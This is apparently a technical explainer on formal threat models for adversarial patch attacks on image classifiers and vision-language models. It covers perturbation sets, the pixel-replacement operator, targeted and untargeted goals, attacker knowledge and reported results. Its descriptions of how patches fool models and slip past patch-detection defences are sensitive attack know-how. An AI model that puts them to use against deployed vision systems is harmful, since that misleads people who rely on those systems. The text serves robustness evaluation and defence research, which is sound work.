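# Formal threat models for adversarial patches: perturbation sets, pixel replacement, and targeted and untargeted attacks

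## Background: image classifiers, adversarial inputs and what a threat model states

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills in freely to make a vision model give a wrong output. The patch may be a square pasted into an image file or a printed sticker placed in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put such a sticker on a table beside a banana. A standard image classifier that had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence then labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

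Results like that are hard to compare because "patch attack" covers many different situations. Attacks can differ in how big the sticker may be, who decides where it goes, whether any wrong label counts or only a specific one such as "toaster", and whether the attacker has the model's code. A formal threat model specifies these conditions by stating what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. Most of the notation it requires is standard in image classification.

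### Images, logits and loss

A digital colour image of height $H$ and width $W$ is an array of $d = 3HW$ numbers, one for each of the red, green and blue channels at each pixel. After scaling, every number lies between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), so an image $x$ is a point in the box $[0,1]^d$. The images in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels, so $d = 3{,}072$.

A classifier $f$ takes an image and returns one real number per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. These scores are the logits. They can have any size and either sign, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one:

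$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$$

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people then read as probabilities:

$$q_c(x) = \frac{\exp(f_c(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(f_j(x))}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is minus the logarithm of the probability on that label:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) = -\log q_y(x)$$

Suppose a model with three classes returns logits of 3 for banana, 1 for toaster and 0 for notebook. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the model predicts banana. The cross-entropy loss is 0.17 if the true label is banana and 2.17 if it is toaster. An attacker can increase the loss on the true label, which training reduces.

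The "confidence" reported in a paper is usually a softmax value, and a softmax value of 0.97 doesn't mean that the model is right 97 times in 100. Some papers, including *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), use $f$ for the probabilities and another letter for the logits, so a formula copied from one paper to another can change meaning.

### The older attack: a small change to every pixel

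An adversarial example is an input built to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change could also cause an error in a different network trained on different data.

"Hardly perceptible" is not a mathematical condition, so researchers needed a stand-in for it. The most common one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They put a ceiling $\epsilon$ on the change to any single value:

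$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The images that satisfy this condition form the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x$, which despite its name is a little box with sides of length $2\epsilon$. The attacker may touch every pixel, but none of them by much. Since the result must still be an image, the attacker's options are

$$\{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The choice of this norm was practical. An 8-bit image file stores values in steps of 1/255 and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not treat two images differently when the differences between their values are too small for the file to record. Yet with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step the network's input format could register, Goodfellow and his co-authors turned a picture that GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, had correctly labelled a panda into one it labelled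 a gibbon.

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained why such tiny changes matter by starting from a linear score, the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Changing each value by $\epsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals $\epsilon a d$, where $a$ is the average absolute weight and $d$ is the number of values. The limit on each change doesn't shrink as $d$ grows, so in an image with enough pixels, many negligible changes can add up to a large one. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. This may not be the full explanation, and theorists are still studying small perturbations, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

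In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the idea in a more general form, which patch research later adopted. They define the attacker's power as a set of allowed perturbations. An attack searches that set for the perturbation with the highest loss. If the loss stays low for every perturbation in the set, no allowed attack works, however skilled the attacker. Their experiments used the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but the argument doesn't depend on that choice.

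Limiting an attacker to changes of size at most $\epsilon$ is also an artificial choice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls threat models of this type highly limited and a poor match for real threats. It still defends them, partly because a precise definition gives researchers something to test, and partly because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. But a model that withstands every change in the $\epsilon$-ball may still fail when someone covers a corner of the image with a sticker, because the sticker moves the image far outside the ball.

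### Goals and capabilities

Carlini and his co-authors divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as does *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019). They argue that researchers must state a threat model because claims about a defence have to be falsifiable. If a researcher says only that a model is "robust", either no experiment can contradict the claim or a trivial one can, since an attacker without limits could repaint the entire image or flip bits in the model's weights.

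The attacker's goal determines which outputs count as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label except the true label $y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, cover both cases with a set of acceptable outputs, $\{t\}$ for a targeted attack and everything but $y$ for an untargeted one. Sets between these two also make sense. Carlini's group gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care a lot about malicious programs that pass as harmless and very little about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

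Capability is what the attacker may do to the input. For the older attack, a norm and a value of $\epsilon$ define it. Patches require more assumptions, and these vary between papers. *CertMask* (2025) and *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) both defend against patches that can hold any pixel values and sit anywhere in the image. *CertMask* assumes a rectangular patch of known size, whereas *Concept-Based Masking* assumes only that the patch is much smaller than the image. A patch too big for the rectangle therefore falls outside the first threat model but may well fall inside the second.

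What counts as breaking a defence depends on what its creators claim. If they claim that their model withstands changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, for example, Carlini's group argue that an attacker must stay within that limit to refute them. An attack that uses a different measure of change may teach the field something useful, but it doesn't refute that claim.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or objectives. The rates can also be calculated differently. Dong's group calculates untargeted success over the images the model originally classified correctly, and targeted success over all images. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 800, the success rate is 50%. The robust accuracy, meaning the share of all images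 still classified correctly under the attack, is 40%, provided that the 200 images the model originally misclassified remain misclassified.

### What the attacker knows

White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. It normally includes knowledge of any defence. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's safety shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A model that truly withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the converse does not hold.

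An attacker with score-based black-box access can submit images and see the score for each class, but can't see inside the model. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives a formal version that also sets a fixed limit on queries. By comparing the scores of slightly different images, an attacker can estimate the gradient. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) applies this to patches. Its attack chooses a patch's position, pixels and size using only a detector's confidence scores, and the paper reports near-complete suppression of detections with a limited number of queries.

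With label-only black-box access (many papers say "decision-based"), the attacker sees only the final label. The label usually stays the same when a pixel changes slightly, so the attacker learns much less from each query. Estimates of how many queries are needed differ. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that these attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes recent black-box techniques that typically need fewer than 1,000. Both may be right, because the first figure covers label-only attacks in general and the second covers efficient recent methods. A threat model that specifies label-only access without a query budget therefore leaves the attacker's strength largely undefined.

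Transfer access requires no outputs from the target model. The attacker uses white-box access to a substitute model to build an adversarial input against it, and hopes that the error carries over to the target, as it did in 2013. Dong and his co-authors assume that the attacker has the training data and can use it to build the substitute. NIST also lists attackers who train the substitute on the target's outputs, which requires queries, and attackers who use several other models and never query the target.

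One paper can combine these categories. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the attacker makes a patch with full knowledge of one person detector, and the evaluation then tests the patch on detectors that the attacker doesn't know. Sources also differ in how they classify query access, which NIST lists under capabilities and Carlini's and Dong's groups treat as knowledge.

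### Replacing a part of the image

Most of this framework existed by 2017, and most of the work that used it concerned changes too small to see. Brown and colleagues asked what an attacker could do without trying to hide the changes. The usual method raises the probability of a target label while keeping every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Brown and colleagues pointed out that this requires the attacker to modify the particular image under attack. They instead replaced part of the image completely and left the rest unchanged.

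A patch attacker changes fewer pixels but can change each one by more. Several of the defences in Dong's benchmark aim to withstand a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10 images. With the linear score described earlier, changing all 3,072 values by that much shifts the score about as much as moving 96 values with average-sized weights, or 32 pixels, all the way from 0 to 1 or back. Thirty-two pixels make a square slightly smaller than 6 by 6. The comparison is rough, because a bright pixel can't get much brighter and real networks aren't linear, but it suggests why a small region can be enough when the attacker has full control of it.

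A physical object also gives an attacker nearly full control of a small region of the image. To shift every pixel of a camera image by at most 8/255, an attacker would have to adjust the whole scene, including the background and lighting, or alter the file after the camera has recorded it. A sticker changes only the part of the scene it covers, and its colours can differ from what was there by as much as the printer allows. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, similarly note that attacks that need every pixel are usually infeasible in the real world, whereas anyone can print a patch as a sticker or poster.

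Physical attacks existed before the adversarial patch. Brown's group cites printed images that remained adversarial when viewed through a camera, a 3D-printed turtle that classifiers took for a rifle, stickers on stop signs, and eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. But the turtle's makers had to manufacture the whole object, and the glasses were made for one attacker's face at one orientation. Brown's group optimised their patch for its average effect over many images and positions, so it didn't depend on the scene, and strangers could print a patch that one person had designed.

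Brown and colleagues argue that a garish sticker can work even though people may notice it, because many systems run without anyone checking each input and a person who does notice the sticker may take it for art. The 2025 work on person detectors adds that papers, phones and posters are already everywhere, so an object shaped like a patch hardly stands out. These arguments seem fair for an unattended camera, but much less so for a checkpoint with a guard.

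Giving up the small-change condition means that something else has to limit the attacker, or the attacker could simply replace the whole picture. The attack on a single image $x$ therefore takes this general form:

$$\min_{(p,m) \in S} J\big(f(A(x,p,m))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the patch content (the pixel values the attacker writes), and $m$ is the mask, an array with 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The perturbation set $S$ contains every pair of content and mask the threat model permits. The replacement operator $A$ writes the patch into the image, $f$ is the model, and $J$ is a loss that gets smaller as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. $J$ represents the attacker's goal, and $S$ and $A$ represent the attacker's capabilities. The attacker's knowledge doesn't appear in the formula because it affects how the attacker can search $S$ but not what $S$ contains.

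## The perturbation set: number, size, shape, location and content of patches

To write down the perturbation set $S$, a researcher has to settle two things. The set of allowed masks, $M$, fixes how many patches there may be, how large they are, what shape they have and where they can go. The set of allowed contents, $C$, fixes which pixel values the attacker may write there. If the limits on content are the same at every location, $S$ contains every combination of the two:

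$$S = \{(p,m) : p \in C,\ m \in M\}$$

A pair in $S$ only becomes an image when the attacker applies it to some $x$. The images reachable from $x$ are

$$S(x) = \{A(x,p,m) : (p,m) \in S\}$$

The usual replacement operator is $A(x,p,m) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$, where $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The result has the patch's values where the mask is 1 and the original values where it is 0.

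Papers use "perturbation set" and "constraint set" for either of these sets, so a reader has to check which one an author means. Mądry and his co-authors' set of allowed perturbations contains changes to an image. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, a defence with provable guarantees, use "constraint set" for the finished images. So do Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, list the feasible regions and define an operator that places a patch on one of them. The letters clash too:

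| | Xiang and colleagues | Metzen and Yatsura | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask $m$ | $\mathbf{p}$ | region $l$ | $\mathrm{P}$ |
| Allowed masks $M$ | $P$ | $\mathcal{L}$ | $\mathbb{P}$ |
| Content $p$ | $\mathbf{x}''$ | $p$ | $x''$ |
| Reachable images $S(x)$ | $\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{x})$ | all $A(x,p,l)$ with $l \in \mathcal{L}$ | $\mathbb{A}(x)$ |

All three definitions give the same reachable images for the same choice of masks. In two of them, the content array is as large as the whole image, but the mask discards everything outside the patch. In Metzen and Yatsura's definition, the array contains only the patch's pixels.

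The 2025 definition differs in what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues study systems that show the user the $k$ most likely labels, such as shopping apps that match a photo to products. Their attacker succeeds only by pushing the true label out of that list, which makes the attack harder without removing any images from $S(x)$.

### Counting the masks

Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly take inputs of 224×224 pixels. A 32×32 patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, or 2.04%. Its top left corner can be in any of 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 rows and 193 columns, so the patch has 193² = 37,249 possible positions. At each position, the attacker chooses 3,072 colour values, three for each pixel in the patch.

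With 256 levels per value, the number of possible contents has about 7,400 digits. A computer can try every position but not every content, so some attacks search the positions exhaustively and use optimization to find the content. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, tried every position and ran projected gradient descent at each one. This method repeatedly changes the pixel values by a small step based on the gradient, then moves any value outside the allowed range back into it.

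The number of masks depends heavily on the rules:

| Allowed masks on a 224×224 image | Number of masks |
|---|---|
| One 32×32 square at a fixed position | 1 |
| One 16×64 rectangle, any position, one orientation | 33,649 |
| One 32×32 square, any position | 37,249 |
| One upright rectangle of exactly 1,024 pixels, any position | 146,645 |
| Two 32×32 squares at different positions | 693,725,376 |
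| Any 1,024 pixels, scattered freely | more than $10^{2000}$ |

The 16×64 rectangle has the same area as the square but fewer possible positions, 209 × 161, because its long side fits in fewer places. The fourth row follows an example from Metzen and Yatsura, who allow every rectangle with a given number of pixels. Five rectangular shapes of 1,024 pixels fit in the image, from 8×128 to 128×8. The figure for two squares counts unordered pairs, including the roughly 9% that overlap.

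Patch size is easy to misread because some papers give it in pixels and others as a share of the image. A 5×5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05% of a 224×224 one. Zhou and colleagues give patch size as side length, so their increase from 16 to 112 pixels multiplies the area by 49, from 0.5% of the image to 25%. Shares are easier to compare across resolutions. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with patches covering 3% of the image, and it misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet images and 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 images.

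Most papers use square patches, mainly for convenience. McCoyd and colleagues restrict the attacker to a square "for simplicity" and add that their defence can handle other shapes if they are known in advance. Allowing any shape would vastly increase the number of possible masks, and some defences have to check every one. A set of squares can still cover other shapes that fit inside them. For example, a 32×32 sticker that appears rotated by 45 degrees in the image fits inside an upright square of roughly 46×46 pixels. A defence that withstands any patch of that size also withstands the rotated sticker, but it has to allow the attacker about twice the area.

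Location can change a result as much as size does. On MNIST, a collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, McCoyd and colleagues found a working position for a 6×6 patch on 45% of the images. Each of those images had 41 working positions on average, out of 529. The patch's success rate against this model is therefore 45% if the attacker can choose the best position after seeing each image, but only about 3.5% if the position is chosen at random.

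The number of patches needs no symbol of its own because a single mask can contain several separate regions. But the number affects which shapes are possible. A threat model that allows two 32×32 squares anywhere also allows a 32×64 rectangle, because the squares can be placed side by side. Xiang and colleagues assume one contiguous region, arguing that even a single patch was still an unsolved problem for provable defences in 2020.

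### What the patch may contain

These definitions mostly leave the content free, so every colour value can be anything from 0 to 1. That is the same as staying within 0.5 of mid-grey:

$$C = \{p : \|p - 0.5\|_\infty \le 0.5\}$$

The allowed contents of a free patch form an $\ell_\infty$ ball, as in the small-perturbation model, but the ball is centred on grey instead of on the original image. Code written for small perturbations needs little change to produce patches. It must update only the pixels under the mask and clip their values to $[0,1]$.

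Stricter content limits move the centre of the ball and shrink its radius. Brown's group also made disguised patches by keeping the content within $\epsilon$ of a chosen picture $p_0$, so that $\|p - p_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The result looks like an ordinary sticker with some noise on it. The ball can also be centred on the pixels the patch covers, which makes the patch a small change to the original pixels. The allowed content, and therefore $S$, then differs from image to image.

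A small $\epsilon$ is meant to make a patch hard to see, but it does this badly. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, compared a patch limited to changes of 16/255 with one that could take any values in $[0,1]$ but whose loss penalized visible change. They showed 28 people pairs of clean and attacked images, and the participants picked out the attacked image 94.5% of the time for the small-$\epsilon$ patch and 4.2% of the time for the other. All the participants had a machine learning background and most knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience doesn't explain the low figure.

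The method, whose name stands for "invisible adversarial patch", exploits the fact that people notice changes more in smooth areas than in busy textures. It scores each location by how much the model relies on it and how well it would hide a change, then places the patch at the highest-scoring one. The patch starts as a copy of the original pixels. Each update changes brightness and saturation but keeps the base colour, and a penalty weights changes in smooth areas more heavily. The optimisation stops when the model's confidence in the target label reaches 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

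Dutta and Zhang used a large 84×84 patch, covering 14% of the image, to make four ImageNet classifiers output "toaster" on more than 99% of the test images. They report that smaller patches are less effective and easier to see. Printed patches had an average success rate of 70%.

The penalty is part of the loss $J$ and does not change $S$, so it raises the loss for a garish patch but still allows it. A visibility limit in $S$ would forbid such a patch, but researchers disagree about whether a threat model should include this limit.

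Requiring patches to be inconspicuous makes sense even without human guards, because an attacker may expect an automatic defence, and many of these search the image for unusually conspicuous regions. Dutta and Zhang tested six such defences. Against one called Jujutsu, the original patch of Brown's group never produced the target label, while the invisible patch did so 99.8% of the time. Another, SAC, held four older attacks to success rates of 11.6% or less but failed against the invisible patch every time.

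One argument against a visibility limit, which McCoyd and colleagues make, is that stickers on road signs are common and people don't remove them straight away. A limit also makes a defence look better than it is, because it excludes patches that a careless or hurried attacker would use. And nobody has a good formula for visibility, as the result for $\epsilon = 16/255$ illustrates. Some papers use size as a substitute. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes patches of 1% to 5% of the image as small "for the purpose of stealthiness". But a bright 1% patch can be obvious, and a 5% limit would exclude the nearly invisible patches, which cover 14% of the image.

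For a claim about a defence, leaving patch content unrestricted seems the better choice. $S$ then includes both inconspicuous and garish patches, so a defence that withstands all of $S$ withstands both. Earlier tests of the defences that failed against the invisible patch had used only conspicuous members of $S$. A visibility limit makes more sense in a study of a specific setting, such as a staffed checkpoint, where a test with human observers is more convincing than a norm.

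### One box per mask

For a fixed mask and free content, $S(x)$ is a box. Every value under the patch ranges over $[0,1]$, and every other value stays the same. For the 32×32 patch, the box has 3,072 free dimensions in an image space of 150,528 dimensions. It is convex, meaning that the average of any two points in it is also in it.

Once the patch can move, $S(x)$ becomes a union of 37,249 boxes and is no longer convex. For example, if one image has a patch in the top left corner and another has a patch in the bottom right, their average contains both patches at half strength. This average differs from $x$ in two distant places, so no single 32×32 patch can produce it.

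Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a single brightness value of 0, and the attacker may overwrite either one, but not both. The reachable images are the points $(a, 0)$ and $(0, b)$, which form two edges of a square that meet at a corner. The average of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lies in the middle of the square, so the attacker can't reach it.

Interval bound propagation, a common technique for proving something about $S(x)$, gives each pixel a range of values and works out what the network could output for any image within those ranges. Since every pixel lies under some mask, a single set of ranges covering all positions would let every pixel take any value. That would describe an attacker who can replace the whole picture, which no useful classifier withstands. The prover therefore has to treat the box for each patch position separately. Metzen and Yatsura criticise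 the first certified patch defence, published by Chiang and colleagues in 2020, because it needs a separate pass through the network for every possible position.

A related threat model lets the attacker change any $k$ pixels, wherever they are. Papers usually describe it with the $\ell_0$ "norm", which counts changed entries and ignores how much each one changes:

$$\{x' \in [0,1]^d : x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ in at most } k \text{ pixels}\}$$

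With $k = 1{,}024$, this set contains every image reachable with one 32×32 patch, and vastly more images. A model that withstands all changes to any 1,024 pixels, scattered or not, therefore also withstands the patch, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

Whether the attacked pixels must be close together matters a lot, because patch defences often depend on it. Xiang and colleagues build theirs on networks that collect evidence from small windows of the image, and one architecture they mention uses windows of 17×17 pixels. With a window at every position, a 224×224 image has 43,264 windows. A 32×32 patch touches at most 2,304 of them, or 5.3%, and the rest give the same evidence as before. If the attacker instead spreads the same 1,024 pixels over the image, one every seven pixels in each direction, every window contains at least four attacked pixels, so none of the evidence is clean.

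### What happens when the set grows

If one perturbation set contains another, the larger one can only help an optimal attacker. For $S_1 \subseteq S_2$,

$$\min_{(p,m)\in S_2} J\big(f(A(x,p,m))\big) \;\le\; \min_{(p,m)\in S_1} J\big(f(A(x,p,m))\big)$$

because the best choice in $S_1$ is still available in $S_2$. The same holds if every image in $S_1(x)$ also belongs to $S_2(x)$, even when the pairs that produce them differ. Under optimal attacks, then, robust accuracy can't rise when the set of reachable images grows.

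If the attacker can choose any pixel values for the patch, a larger patch can produce every image that a smaller one can. A 20×20 square always fits inside some 32×32 square, and the attacker can fill the rest with the original pixels. "Exactly 32×32" and "at most 32×32" therefore allow the same set of images, which includes the unchanged image $x$. This is why Xiang and colleagues need the defender to know only an upper bound on the patch size.

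The argument fails when the patch's content is restricted. An attacker whose patch must resemble a chosen picture can't reproduce the original pixels, so a larger patch may cover pixels the attacker would rather leave unchanged.

Measured success rates usually follow the rule when only the size changes. In McCoyd and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, success rose from 19% for 4×4 patches to 45% for 6×6 and 80% for 8×8. On Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, success rose from 27% for 4×4 to 50% for 5×5 and 60% for 6×6. These attacks were targeted, with the target drawn from the classes to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, so untargeted rates would probably be higher.

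Splitting a patch into smaller pieces also enlarges the set, provided the attacker can place the pieces freely. Four 16×16 patches can form one 32×32 patch or be placed separately. Sixteen 8×8 patches can cover any pixels those four can. Splitting down to 1,024 single pixels gives the $\ell_0$ set again.

### Several patches at once

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, object that most defences assume a single patch. Their defence filters the image to suppress suspicious pixels, classifies many partly hidden copies of it, and decides the label by vote. They tested it on ImageNet with one to four patches made by LaVAN, a 2018 attack that puts small patches away from the main object. They compared it with Smoothed-ViT, ECViT and a ResNet-50 that also votes over partly hidden copies. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. This measure is stricter than a count of correct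 labels because the true label must win the vote by a margin.

| Patches | Area of each | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 53.2 | 43.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 1% | 51.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 2% | 46.7 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 1% | 48.4 | 39.9 | 29.8 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 3% | 40.2 | 38.4 | 27.0 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 1% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 18.3 |
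| 1 | 4% | 36.7 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 20.1 |

Smoothed-ViT loses 12.6 points and Filtered-ViT 6.9 when the attack goes from one 1% patch to four, which supports the claim that the new defence copes better with several patches. More surprisingly, when the total area is held equal at 2% or 3%, all four models do worse against one large patch than against several small ones. At 4%, the three older models do slightly worse against four small patches than against one large one, but Filtered-ViT does much worse against the large patch, scoring 36.7% compared with 46.3% against the four small ones.

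This doesn't contradict the argument about splitting, because the patches in this experiment are fixed in the corners of the image. Four small patches in four corners can't form one large patch, so neither perturbation set contains the other, and theory doesn't determine which should be worse. Because the positions are fixed, the table also gives little evidence about an attacker who can search for better ones.

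Filtered-ViT's accuracy on clean images also falls, from 85.1% in the first row to 67.5% in the last, even though these images contain no patch. The defence's settings presumably changed from row to row, in which case the attack isn't responsible for the whole drop in robust accuracy.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker some choice of location. The attack targets vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. It divides the image into a 7×7 grid and alters up to four of the 49 cells, each of which would be 32×32 pixels on a 224×224 image. The attacker can choose one to four cells in 231,525 ways, far fewer than the 694 million pairs of freely placed squares.

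In HardPatch, the attacker sees only the model's text output. The attack first blacks out each cell in turn and records how much the model's answer changes. It then optimises noise in each cell, from most to least sensitive, by trying random variations. It stops when the answer is close enough to the attacker's target text or when it has used four cells.

Ai and colleagues score targeted attacks by the similarity between the model's answer and the target text "Unknown", on a scale from 0 to 1. For image classification on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the scores rose with the number of cells:

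| Maximum cells | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.626 | 0.681 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.772 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.875 | 0.839 |

These similarity scores don't translate into a percentage of successful attacks, and clean images already scored between about 0.39 and 0.47. The attack stops once the similarity passes 0.8, so the small gain from the fourth cell may partly reflect the stopping rule. The choice of cells matters, since taking four cells in random order lowered the score for BLIP-2 from 0.862 to 0.714.

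The content of the patches also matters. In a control experiment, blacking out the cells without adding noise gave 0.463 on BLIP-2, compared with 0.841 for the full attack, so the attack does more than hide parts of the picture.

Most of these experiments also limit the perturbation to $\epsilon = 16/255$. Ai and colleagues describe their method as replacing cells with noise, but their formula adds a perturbation to the original image. If the limit applies to that perturbation, the attacker controls where the changes go but can make only small ones, and is much weaker than an attacker who can set every pixel in four squares freely.

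On that reading, their comparison with noise spread over the whole image shows how far a real attack can fall short of an optimal one. With the same $\epsilon$, the whole-image attacker can produce every image the four-cell attacker can, and many more, so an optimal attacker would do at least as well with the larger set. Yet in a comparison of black-box methods, the whole-image attack reached a success score of 0.69 with 300 queries, and the four-cell attack reached 0.81 with 150. An attacker who learns about the model only by querying it has to search the set, and the larger set made the search harder.

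## The replacement operator: how a patch enters the image

The replacement operator is a sum of two terms:

$$A(x,p,m) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The image $x$, the content $p$ and the mask $m$ are arrays of the same size. The first term sets the covered pixels to zero and keeps the rest, and the second term fills the covered pixels with values from $p$. In a colour image, the mask is the same for all three channels, so the patch replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values together.

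Take a grey image of 4×4 pixels and a 2×2 patch in the middle:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\\0.2&0.6&0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.5&0.7&0.4\\0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}\quad m=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad p=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1.0&0.0&0\\0&0.2&0.9&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two terms and their sum are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\\0.2&0&0&0.4\\0.2&0&0&0.4\\0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1.0&0.0&0\\0&0.2&0.9&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\\0.2&1.0&0.0&0.4\\0.2&0.2&0.9&0.4\\0.2&0.2&0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

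The zeros around the patch in $p$ are only placeholders. Nothing remains of the four original values under the patch.

### Replacement and addition

Attacks that make small changes add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. Restricting the perturbation to a region gives $x + m\odot\delta$. If the attacker adds the same four numbers instead of replacing the pixels with them, the covered pixels become 1.6 and 0.8 in the upper row and 0.7 and 1.6 in the lower row. These values still depend on the original pixels. The 0.8, for example, is unchanged because the attacker added 0 to it.

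The two values of 1.6 are too large for an image, so the attacker has to clip them to 1. Replacement doesn't need clipping if the values in $p$ already lie between 0 and 1, because every pixel in the result comes from either $x$ or $p$. With addition, the sum has to stay in that range, so *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (2020), which adds small changes to an irregular region, requires $x + m\odot\delta$ to lie within $[0,1]$.

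Addition can produce the same image as replacement if the attacker sets $\delta = p - x$ under the mask. In the example, this means adding 0.4, −0.8, −0.3 and 0.2. If $\delta$ can take any value from −1 to 1, and clipping follows, the two operators have the same reachable images $S(x)$. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) uses the additive form and notes that a limit of $\epsilon = 1$ leaves the attacker unrestricted. That requires the attacker to be able to darken pixels as well as brighten them, so the paper's printed formula, which limits the changes to between 0 and $\epsilon$, probably contains a slip.

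The match holds for only one image at a time, because $\delta$ depends on $x$. Suppose the attacker adds the same $\delta$ to an image that is black under the patch. After clipping, the covered pixels are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.2 instead of the intended 1.0, 0.0, 0.2 and 0.9. A single $\delta$ can guarantee the same pixels on every image only by adding −1 or 1, which makes each covered pixel pure black or pure white. Replacement puts the same content on every image, as an opaque sticker does.

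Notation does not reliably show which operator a paper uses. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write $\delta$ for noise meant "to replace this area rather than be added to it". Sharma and colleagues also overwrite the pixels but call $\delta$ "adversarial patch noise" and use $p$ for the mask. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, define an "additive patch" and write pasting with a plus sign, but their formula is the replacement formula. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) expresses a replaced region as $x + r$, where $r$ is the difference the replacement makes.

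A factor of $1-m$ in front of $x$ usually means that the patch replaces the original pixels instead of being added to them. An exception is the general formula in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a defence against many kinds of patch. The formula has this factor, but it fills the masked region with the output of a second function that also receives the original image and could therefore add to it. Jing and colleagues say that this function typically replaces the pixels completely in attacks that work in the physical world.

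### Content outside the image range

Some attacks don't limit the patch's pixel values, so the patch can hold numbers that no image file can store. Karmon and colleagues compare this to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. They tested patches with and without the limit on the classifier Inception v3, placing them in the bottom right corner of 100 images. Unlimited patches made the target label the most likely one in 89% of attempts, compared with 74.1% for patches clipped to $[0,1]$ after every update. Clipping also lowered the rate for any wrong label from 100% to 78.9%.

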